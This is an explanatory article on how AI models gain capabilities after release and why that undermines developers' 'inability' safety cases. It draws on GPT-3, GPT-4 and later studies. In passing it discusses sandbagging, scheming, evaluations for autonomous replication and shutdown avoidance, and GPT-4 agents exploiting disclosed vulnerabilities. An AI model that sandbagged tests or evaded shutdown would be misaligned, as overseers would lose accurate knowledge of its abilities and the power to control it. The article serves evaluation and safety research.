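# How AI models gain capabilities after release, and what that does to claims that they are not dangerous

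## What an inability claim says, and how it can stop being true

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training it on data. Before releasing a new model, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic test what it can do. Some of these pre-release evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. If the model does badly on them, the developer will often cite the result as a reason why release is acceptable.

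After release, users write better prompts for the model, connect it to other software, sometimes train it further, and run it for longer than the testers did. This can raise its performance above the level the developer measured. The increase is a post-release gain, and a large enough one undermines the reason for releasing the model.

### The argument from inability

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. The practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough. The developer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise. The developer also has to state the argument's scope, meaning the conditions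 under which it holds. Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, though most practitioners think they are effective.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four families. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability), that the measures around it prevent it from doing so (control), that it could cause one but would not (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers say it is safe (deference). An inability claim is the claim that a model lacks the capability to cause a given harm, even without safeguards.

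Developers rely on inability arguments because they don't have to show that their filters will withstand attack, or anything about what the model would choose to do. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose this argument for the cyber risk template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* because it is the simplest and best understood one available. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, says in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making this argument, whether or not they write it down. But the argument won't hold indefinitely. Clymer and colleagues rate it strong on practicality and weak on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

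Inability claims are usually judged against a capability threshold, the level of capability at which a developer says that stronger safeguards or a halt are required. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds such thresholds in the policies of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others. Thresholds can determine whether a model's capabilities trigger a safety protocol. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two releases of April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" on its cyber scale, which triggered deployment safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on one demanding attack exercise, fully completing it in six of ten attempts against GPT-5.5's two in ten, but it triggered no protocol because Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

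### One test, many settings

Clymer and colleagues lay out the steps of an inability argument. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real thing. If the model fails the proxy tasks in the laboratory, the last step is to infer that it could not cause the harm anywhere else, for as long as it is in use.

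Inferring from a test score that a model cannot do something takes many steps, because the score describes the model in a particular setup. The evaluators choose a prompt and set a token budget, the total amount of text that the model may read and write in one attempt. They may put the model inside a scaffold, a program that runs it in a loop, gives it tools and memory, and feeds results back to it. They may allow retrieval, in which software fetches outside text and adds it to the model's input, so the model can use facts it did not learn in training. They may also try fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training on a smaller set of data or tasks. All this work to get a model to show the most it can do on a task is called elicitation.

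Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without these details is really a claim about a testing configuration. Their audit of academic papers, which did not cover developers' own reports, found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning mode was on. They also calculate how small shortfalls compound. If a test has nine such settings and each captures 95% of what it could, the whole test captures 0.95⁹, or about 63%. At 90% each, it captures about 39%. The calculation treats the settings as independent, which they admit is a simplification, because a favorable setting can make up for an unfavorable one.

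A little notation helps. Write C(w, s) for the score of a model with weights w under settings s, where s covers the prompt, scaffold, tools, retrieval, token budget and number of attempts. Evaluators measure C(w₀, s₀), a single point. With θ as the threshold, the inability claim is that

C(w, s) < θ for every w and s that anyone will reach while the model is in use.

If the model runs only on the developer's servers, w stays at w₀ unless the developer updates it or sells fine-tuning as a service. Users can still change nearly everything in s. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can change its w as well, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

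A measured score gives a lower bound on a model's capability, but an inability claim needs an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on what particular models will score on a risk metric in a particular deployment setting. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) uses a purely theoretical model to work out what happens when evaluators have only a lower bound. If their tests rarely detect anything beyond a certain level of danger, their estimates fall further and further below the true capability once the system passes that level.

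Real safety cases do not always make clear which w and s they cover. Google DeepMind published a case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised it as unusually explicit, but they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in its release decision or written it as research.

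### Three ways for the claim to fail

Let m be the score that the evaluators report. Let M(t, E) be the best score that anyone could get from the released model t months after release with effort E, where effort means money, skill and time. Write V for the evaluators' effort and A for the attackers'. The distance between the report and what attackers reach by month T then splits into three parts:

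M(T, A) − m = [M(0, V) − m] + [M(0, A) − M(0, V)] + [M(T, A) − M(0, A)]

The first bracket is missed capability, which is what the evaluators could have found with the methods and resources they had, but did not. The middle bracket is outspending, the extra capability attackers get by putting more work into methods already known on release day. The last is later addition, the extra capability that comes from methods, tools or training data that did not exist at release. Missed capability and later addition differ in when the method became available. For example, the gain from a prompting trick is missed capability if the trick was public when the evaluators ran their tests, but later addition, for which they can't fairly be blamed, if someone invented it after release.

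A claim that was true when the developer made it becomes false only when capability is added later. With missed capability, the claim was false from the start. With outspending, it was already false about attackers with enough resources, though perhaps true about everyone else.

Developers need better testing before release to avoid missing capabilities that a model already has. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) recommends state-of-the-art scaffolds, repeated rounds of finding and fixing the model's mistakes, and fine-tuning on correct examples where possible. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that prompting does not, and it offers some protection against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Failure after fine-tuning is not conclusive evidence of inability, because the model may be able to solve the task by a method that the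 training examples do not contain.

The number of trials also limits what an evaluation can show. Suppose that a 1% success rate would be dangerous and that the model fails every trial. Evaluators then need 299 independent trials to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. For a rate of 0.1%, they need 2,995. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this kind of test to published results in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* and find that several widely cited negative findings have too little data to support the policy claims based on them. More trials reduce only the uncertainty about the success rate with the tested scaffold, s₀, and don't show how the model would perform with a different one.

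Even careful pre-release testing cannot measure capabilities that are added later. No evaluator can try a scaffold that nobody has written, and *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a developer probably cannot produce a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". A developer can forecast how far methods will improve and require a safety margin, a gap between measured capability and the threshold that allows for unseen gains and errors. It can also retest the released model as methods improve, and withdraw it if the inability claim no longer holds. Clymer and colleagues note that withdrawal works only while the weights are secure, so the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on the margin alone.

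DeepMind's case relies partly on the model lacking situational awareness, which is roughly a grasp of its own circumstances. The outside reviewers of the case point out that this ability also makes for a better product, so DeepMind is working to add something that would invalidate its own argument. The reviewers ask for the case to state what observed behaviour would make it void.

To account for attackers who could outspend them, evaluators need to find out who those attackers are and what they can afford. METR (2024) sets the target for elicitation at the capabilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", rather than those of the model exactly as it stands. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy under which evaluators extrapolate their elicitation effort to the resources of the relevant attackers. The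 review gives the policy 75% on this point and criticizes it for not stating what those resources are. If evaluators know how scores rise with spending, they can test at several small budgets and project upwards without matching a state's budget, but they have to rely on the trend holding at larger budgets.

A developer could instead cap each user's token budget or watch accounts for signs of attack. These measures may be sensible, but both are safeguards, and a claim that depends on safeguards becomes a control argument. The developer then has to show that attackers cannot get round them, for example by opening more accounts, which is the kind of work the inability claim was supposed to make unnecessary.

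### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented. A developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks and has set its threshold at 50 solved tasks. The model's weights are the same in every row of the table.

| Setting (invented numbers) | Tasks solved | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluation | 34 | none |
| Prompt corrected, so that the model stops garbling its commands | 38 | missed capability |
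| Ten times the token budget as well | 47 | outspending |
| New scaffold as well, which a hobbyist publishes in month four | 58 | later addition |

The developer reports 34 and releases the model 16 tasks below the threshold. None of the three gains would close that gap alone, but together they add 24 tasks, which puts the model over the threshold by month six.

If the developer repeats its original test in month six, with the original prompt, budget and scaffold, it will get about 34 again. Retesting helps only if the developer updates these settings to match what users are doing. Crediting each gain to one cause is also a little artificial. A large token budget may be useful only with a scaffold that keeps good notes, and in that case the order of the changes affects how much of the gain is credited to each, but not the total.

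A score of 58 also does not prove that the model can do the harm, because the proxy tasks may be easier than the real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that chemical and biological evaluations generally assess single tools, whereas real work from start to finish might involve several AI systems, so it is unclear whether the results understate or overstate the risk. In the example, the developer's stated reason for thinking the model safe no longer holds. The AI Security Institute holds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold, even before any result crosses it.

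### "Post-deployment enhancements", 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already described most of this in July 2023. It used the term "post-deployment enhancements" for modifications made to AI models after their initial deployment. The white paper's 24 contributors came from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It listed five techniques: fine-tuning, asking the model to reason step by step, external tools, automated searches for better prompts, and software frameworks for building a model into larger programs. It suggested that a model's abilities might vary with its tools, as a carpenter's do, so the model and its tools together could improve while the model itself barely changed.

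The white paper grouped users' discoveries with these modifications. Step-by-step prompting, for example, had improved results without any change to the weights. The paper also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people before learning some of what the model can do. In the terms used above, such discoveries are missed capability or later addition, depending on when the technique became known. The white paper did not make this distinction and hardly needed to, since its question was what a regulator should require once new information arrives.

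The white paper proposed that developers regularly repeat a light version of the risk assessment, for example every three months, taking new enhancement techniques into account. If a first assessment found no severe risk but left notable uncertainty about later enhancements, developers would restrict transfers of the weights to high-risk parties and monitor the model closely for a period such as 12 months before treating it as safe. They would also keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice, so they would not release its weights openly until that appeared safe enough. In a survey of 51 experts that the white paper cites, 97% agreed that developers should continue testing models for dangerous capabilities after deployment. Safety cases have been slow to reflect this, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) was still calling for "careful, through-life consideration"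 of what systems can do.

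## From GPT-3 to GPT-4: abilities found after release, 2020 to 2024

OpenAI published the paper on its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. The company made no formal claim about what the model could not do, but the paper listed tasks on which GPT-3 did badly, and by 2022 other researchers were doing far better on similar tasks. Some of their gains came from prompts alone, and others came from newer versions of the model that OpenAI offered under similar names. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it stated what it thought the model could not do in cybersecurity and autonomous replication, and it described the limits of its tests.

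### GPT-3 in 2020

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, could pick up a task from examples in its input. In few-shot prompting, the user puts solved examples, typically 10 to 100, before the new question. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction. None of these methods changes the model's weights.

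Including examples in the prompt greatly improved GPT-3's scores on some tasks. In one test, it had to recover a word after a random punctuation mark or space was inserted between the letters. It succeeded 8.3% of the time with an instruction alone, 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with a hundred. This doesn't count as a post-release gain, because OpenAI already knew about few-shot prompting and tested GPT-3 with it. But testing with instructions alone would have greatly understated GPT-3's ability on this task.

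The arithmetic tests used 2,000 random problems of each type. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions and 80.2% of three-digit additions right. Its accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and below 10% with five. It got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right, and 21.3% of problems that combine three single-digit numbers, such as 9 × (7 + 5). The model had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

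GPT-3's results on reasoning were mixed. Adding examples to the prompt barely changed its score on a hard set of school science questions (51.4% without, 51.5% with), though it helped on another set. On deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, and its developers could not find a phrasing of the task that worked. They also reported that none of their models could reverse the letters in a word, and GPT-3 got only 0.44% right even with a hundred examples. One likely reason is that the model receives text in chunks, often several letters long, and has to work out the spelling inside each chunk.

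Most of these findings are scores under a stated setup, so they remain true even if someone later finds a better prompt. The claim about reversing words is broader because it doesn't specify a setup. Brown and colleagues also left fine-tuning to future work, so the paper could not support a claim about what the model would do after further training.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google described a small change to the few-shot prompt in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote out the working in each solved example instead of giving only the answer, as was usual. The model then wrote out its own working for the new question. The table paraphrases their illustration.

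| | Ordinary few-shot prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many now? | The same |
| Answer supplied with the example | 11 | 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11, so 11 |
| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many now? | The same |
| Model's output | 27 (wrong) | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9, so 9 (right) |

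The method was tested on several sets of maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps, the score of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. On MultiArith, an easier set, its score rose from 33.8% to 91.7%.

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each new piece can draw on what it has already written, so writing out its working gives it intermediate results to use. Wei and colleagues tested other explanations with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights. Chain-of-thought prompts raised its score on GSM8K from 6.5% to 14.3%. When they had it write a row of dots in place of the working, it scored 6.4%, so extra computation alone was not enough. When it gave the working after the answer, it scored 6.1%.

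The method did not help small models and made some worse. A version of GPT-3 with roughly 6.7 billion weights scored 4.0% on GSM8K without the method and 2.4% with it. Anyone who first tried the method on a small model would have had good reason to abandon it.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed that the solved examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then fed its text back with a second prompt to get the final answer. With text-davinci-002, accuracy on MultiArith rose from 17.7% to 78.7% when they added the phrase, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

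Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, and the scores varied widely with the wording. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, while "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly less than the model scored with no added phrase. A tester who tried only "Let's think" would have found a real gain but still underestimated the model by 20 points.

Some of the apparent gains were due to prompt formatting. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step phrase seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues used a plainer request for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it. The low first score evidently came from how the prompt asked for the answer. On MultiArith, the phrase still raised accuracy from 22.7% to 79.3% with the plainer request.

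### Which GPT-3?

The famous before-and-after numbers come from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions after the 2020 paper. Kojima and colleagues note that it used data up to June 2021. They also tested davinci, the original version from the 2020 paper, and put those results near the end of their appendix. These are the MultiArith scores.

| Version | Instruction only | With "Let's think step by step" | Solved examples | Examples with working |
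|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (original GPT-3) | 3.3% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 47.8% | 14.0% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% | 33.7% | 93.0% |

The first row gives the clearest evidence of a post-release gain. With the 2020 weights, showing the working in the examples raised the score more than fivefold, from 8.1% to 44.3%, still far below the 93.0% that the newer version reached. Neither paper tested the original model on GSM8K, so the rise there from 15.6% to 46.9% is not a measurement of the GPT-3 of May 2020.

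The table also shows that credit is hard to divide between prompts and training. The score rises 75.4 points from the top-left cell to 78.7%. If the step-by-step phrase is added first, it accounts for 15.7 points and the newer weights for 59.7, but if the newer weights come first, they account for 14.4 points and the phrase for 61.0. The order matters because the extra training made the model much better at using the phrase. Researchers have since tried to express prompting gains as equivalent training compute, and those estimates also depend on the choice of model.

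These results are consistent with the scores that Brown and colleagues reported, which measured answers given without working. But a reader might have inferred from those scores that a model of this kind could not do arithmetic in several steps, and that inference was wrong. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

In the paper's appendix, two co-authors tried to write chain-of-thought prompts that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, and failed despite their best efforts. A third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. If the first two had been the only evaluators, they would have reported that the model couldn't do it. Reversing a list is different from reversing the letters of a word, so this doesn't refute the claim from 2020, but it suggests that it is rash to say flatly that a model cannot do something.

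Both papers cite earlier work, from 2021, in which researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 and reached 33% on GSM8K, or 55% with a second model that checked its answers. Someone with training data and a budget could therefore already get strong results, but chain-of-thought prompting made comparable results available to anyone who could type a few examples.

By 2026, multi-step school arithmetic is routine for leading models. Developers train these models to reason before answering, and many of the models do so without a special prompt.

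### What OpenAI said GPT-4 could not do

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) came with a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and how it tested for them. OpenAI wrote in the card that GPT-4 could help with parts of a cyberattack, such as drafting deceptive emails, and could explain some vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. It also wrote that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools at exploiting vulnerabilities and worse than them at finding new ones.

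OpenAI had hired outside security experts to test this. They found that GPT-4 could explain a flaw if the program's code fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, but did poorly at turning known flaws into working attacks. The card attributed these limits to the model's tendency to make things up and the size of its context window. It gave no success rates for these tests, so later researchers had no baseline for comparison.

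The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself, acquire money or computing power, and avoid shutdown without human help. The team gave GPT-4 a simple scaffold that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself, and found the model ineffective at the task.

OpenAI acknowledged the limits of that result. The team had only early versions of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune them. The released version had a longer context window and was better at solving problems, and both differences were relevant to why the early versions had failed. The card said that a reliable judgement would require further tests on the final model, with fine-tuning. In the notation of the previous section, the team had not measured C(w₀, s₀), because they never had the released weights w₀.

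So the card supports only a narrow claim about some early versions of GPT-4 in one simple scaffold. It is weak evidence that nobody could get the released GPT-4 to replicate. The team did at least test with chain-of-thought reasoning and a scaffold, which an evaluator in 2020 would be unlikely to have thought of.

### GPT-4 in Minecraft

In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, *Voyager* (2023) showed what GPT-4 could do with a better scaffold in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world, gather materials and craft better and better tools. The scaffold prompted GPT-4 to choose a suitable next goal and write a short program to reach it. It then returned the game's feedback and any error messages so that GPT-4 could correct the program, and prompted the model to check whether it had succeeded. It saved working programs for later use.

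The agent collected 3.3 times as many distinct items as earlier scaffolds and reached some crafting stages up to 15.3 times faster. It made a diamond tool, the hardest stage in the comparison, in one of three runs, while the other scaffolds never did. Those scaffolds also ran on GPT-4, so the difference came from the program around the model. The one success shows that the agent could reach that stage, but three runs are too few to estimate how often it would.

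*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, a survey from later in 2023, called Voyager the first agent of its kind in Minecraft and suggested that an AI able to master real-world techniques by itself might not be far off. That is a lot to infer from a game with no security teams or bills to pay, where mistakes have minor consequences. Nobody asked Voyager to acquire real resources or avoid shutdown, so its result does not contradict the system card on replication.

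Voyager showed that a scaffold could keep GPT-4 working on a task for a long time when it had quick feedback and a way to store what worked. This does weaken one reason for believing the card's conclusion, the assumption that GPT-4 would lose track of what it was doing in any long task. Coding agents in 2026 routinely write code, read the errors and try again.

### Known vulnerabilities, April 2024

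The closest later test of the card's cybersecurity statement came 13 months after GPT-4's release. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a scaffold of 91 lines of code and tested it on 15 vulnerabilities in isolated copies of real software. A "one-day" vulnerability is one that has been disclosed but not yet patched on a given system.

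Given the public description of each flaw, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 within five attempts, a pass@5 score of 86.7%. Single attempts succeeded 40.0% of the time on average. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none in the same scaffold. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15, or 7%.

Fifteen vulnerabilities is a small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for 13 successes out of 15, and from 0.2% to 32% for one success out of 15. Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because the vulnerabilities were not a random sample. Fang and colleagues used only open-source software and dropped the flaws they could not reproduce, so the results may not carry over to commercial software.

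According to the paper, 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's stated knowledge cutoff, and GPT-4 exploited 9 of those 11. This is a fair answer to the concern that it had seen the answers in training. But the agent could also search the web during the test. If instructions for exploiting a flaw were already online, it might have found and followed them, which would be a less impressive ability than working out the attack from the description. Only a run with search switched off could distinguish the two. The researchers also left their prompt out of the public version for ethical reasons and offered it on request, which makes outside checks slower.

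If GPT-4 carries out such an attack with the help of a search engine, that counts against the claim that it cannot do so, since an attacker might not care where the instructions came from. But the search engine matters a lot if the claim is about GPT-4's skill as a security researcher.

Fang and colleagues report that, without the description, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in 33.3% of all cases and in 55.6% of those after the cutoff. The first figure is 5 of 15, but the second cannot be right as stated, because there were 11 cases after the cutoff and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%, which is 5 of 9. The error does not affect the main result, but it is a reason to treat the secondary analysis with care.

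The comparison with older software is also weaker than it looks. Two widely used security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, scored zero, but the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws and say that neither tool can exploit a vulnerability autonomously. The system card had compared GPT-4 with existing tools in general, which people normally use with some skill. The study did not test what a skilled person could do with these tools.

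The GPT-4 used in the paper appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, a later version with a much larger context window. The paper gives a knowledge cutoff of November 6, 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, and the prices it lists also match that version. In an average run, the model read 347,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) over about 24 actions, or roughly 14,000 tokens at a time if each action took one call to the model. The standard GPT-4 of March 2023 could take in only about 8,000 at a time. The system card had named the short context window as a cause of GPT-4's weakness, and OpenAI had since enlarged it.

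The study is good evidence against one part of the card, if we take that part to cover everything sold as GPT-4. By April 2024, a model with that name could exploit many known flaws from their descriptions. The study does not show that the card was wrong about the model of March 2023. The result for finding unknown flaws, one in 15, is fairly consistent with the card.

Later accounts of the study have tended to include the higher figure and omit the lower one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the 87% but not the 7%. It also describes a follow-up in which teams of agents that share information exploited flaws without a published description. Google's Project Naptime also found in 2024 that scaffolds can change security results considerably, so the 7% was the score of one simple agent, not a limit on what GPT-4 could do.

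Leading models of 2026 routinely exploit known vulnerabilities in tests, and some, such as Claude Mythos Preview, can complete a whole attack exercise.

### How long the discoveries took

Each delay below is measured from the month OpenAI published the model's paper to the month the researchers published theirs. These delays overstate how long the discoveries took, because research takes time to write up and some users may have found the same tricks earlier without telling anyone.

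| Later result | Delay from the original model | Version behind the headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought examples, January 2022 | 20 months from GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
| "Let's think step by step", May 2022 | 24 months from GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
| Voyager, May 2023 | 2 months from GPT-4 | GPT-4 of March 2023 |
| Known vulnerabilities, April 2024 | 13 months from GPT-4 | Probably GPT-4 Turbo, about 5 months old |

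The first two delays are shorter if they are measured from the arrival of the model version that produced the well-known scores. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on data up to June 2021, so the model was less than a year old when Kojima and colleagues tested it in April and May 2022.

Kojima and colleagues credit the idea of asking for steps to Reynolds and McDonell, who suggested the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" in early 2021 but did not measure it across a range of tasks. With that prompt, text-davinci-002 scores 72.2% on MultiArith. Nobody had published the technique when the original GPT-3 came out, so for that model it was a later addition. It was a missed capability for text-davinci-002, because the prompt was already public and anyone evaluating the new version could have tried it.

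The GPT-4 agents also combined a method available at the model's release with a later change to the model. Fang and colleagues built their agents on ReAct, a way of alternating reasoning with tool use that other researchers had published in 2022, so an evaluator could have used it when GPT-4 was released in March 2023. The longer context window came with a new version of the model, and a developer can rerun its tests when it releases such a version.

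Anderljung and colleagues suggested 12 months of close monitoring. For GPT-3, that period would have ended in May 2021, eight months before the first chain-of-thought paper. A reviewer who had read Reynolds and McDonell might have caught the gain in time, but only by measuring the effect of their prompt, and no one published that measurement until 2022.

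## Measuring gains in units of training compute

The gains from GPT-3 and GPT-4 are hard to compare because chain of thought added points on a maths test, while Voyager added items in Minecraft. In December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit for all such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They converted each gain into the extra computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. They chose training compute because models' general abilities rise fairly predictably with it. Theirs was the first broad estimate of this kind.

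The estimates cover everything done to a model after pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which it learns from general text, so they can include gains made before release. One example is the training that OpenAI gave GPT-3 to make it follow instructions. If a developer does this training before its safety tests, its test scores already include the benefit.

### Five types of enhancement

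Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five types:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something outside itself, such as a calculator or a web browser.
- Prompting enhancements change the text that the model receives, for example by adding solved examples.
- Scaffolding enhancements put the model in a scaffold, which may pass information between several copies of it.
- Solution choice enhancements generate several candidate answers and pick one, for example the most common.
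- Data enhancements produce more or better material for fine-tuning.

The types overlap. Many scaffolds also generate several candidates and choose among them, and retrieval counts as a tool even though the model needs some fine-tuning to use it well.

### The definition

Davidson and colleagues call their unit the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C, without the technique, and measure its performance p.
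2. Measure the performance p\* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p\*.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

The definition assumes that developers train every model compute-optimally, splitting the compute between model size and training data in the way that gives the best performance.

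The third step is the difficult one, because usually nobody has trained a model of exactly the right size. Often the best available evidence is that a small model with the technique beats a larger model without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and training Toolformer's base model took about 1.5 × 10²², so the gain on those tests is above 20. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator, so the gain on that task is about 1.

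### One calculation in full

Sometimes the small model with the technique doesn't beat the larger one, and the gain has to be estimated from a fitted curve, as with process-based verification. A verifier is a model trained to rate proposed solutions, so that a system can write many solutions to a maths problem and submit the highest-rated one. Earlier verifiers were trained only on whether the final answer was right, while process-based verifiers were trained on people's judgements of every step of the reasoning.

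With the older kind of verifier, a small model solved 52% of the problems in a maths test. Process-based feedback added about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the training compute scored 72% with the older verifier, which is 20 points more than the small one. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then 8 points is 8/20 of the effect of a 200-fold increase, and

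C′/C = 200^(8/20) = 200^0.4 ≈ 8.

More generally, if a tenfold increase in training compute adds b points and a technique adds Δ points, the gain is 10^(Δ/b). Here b is about 8.7. Because the measured improvement is in the exponent, small errors in it can change the gain substantially. An improvement of 6 points would give a gain of about 5, and 10 points would give about 14. The line is also based on only two scores, which are too few to show whether it is straight.

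### What the techniques gain and cost

The table gives seven of the estimates. One-time cost is the compute used for any fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute. Running cost is the compute per use, as a multiple of what it was before.

| Technique | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
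| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | Above 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests; about 2 on some others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 |
| LATS, a coding agent | Scaffolding | Above 10 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems | None | About 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Solution choice | Above 26 on school maths | About 0.05% | 200 |
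| Process-based feedback | Solution choice | About 8 on maths, on top of an ordinary verifier | About 0.001% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | Data | About 5 on two easier benchmarks, above 67 on two harder ones | About 10% | 1 |

Most of the techniques in the survey improve a model as much as increasing its training compute more than fivefold would, and fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000, and 0.01%, roughly the share OpenAI needed to teach GPT-3 to use a web browser, is $5,000. A great many organisations can afford these additions, though very few can afford the original training run. Davidson and colleagues cite this as a reason for developers to leave a safety margin when they decide whether to release a model.

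The compute figures leave out people's time. Process-based feedback used only 0.001% as much compute as training, but it also needed human judgements on 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each. An 80-fold increase in the compute needed to run a model would matter to a company with millions of customers, but it might not deter an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

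The LATS entry depends on which score for GPT-4 is used. LATS makes a model try several versions of a program, test them, and reflect on the failures before trying again. The entry's lower bound of 10 comes from GPT-3.5 with LATS beating GPT-4 without it, since GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train, although OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for either model. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, 2024) collected four published scores for GPT-4 on HumanEval without a scaffold, ranging from 67% to 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, which easily beats the lowest of those scores but falls just short of the highest. If the highest score is used, the comparison does not support a lower bound of 10. The paper also puts the running cost with LATS at about 168 times that of the model alone, rather than 80 times,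 and LATS's developers confirmed the higher figure.

### How far to trust the estimates

Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers, generally one per technique, and ran no experiments themselves. Those papers were written to show that the technique works. Researchers tend to choose tests on which their method does well, and they are more likely to include a comparison with a bigger model if it is flattering. The survey adds to this upward bias by normally keeping the highest gain among the valid comparisons on each benchmark, though its use of lower bounds pushes the estimates down. Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in the individual estimates but think they are informative in aggregate. This seems right for random errors, which tend to cancel, but averaging would not remove a bias common to most of the papers.

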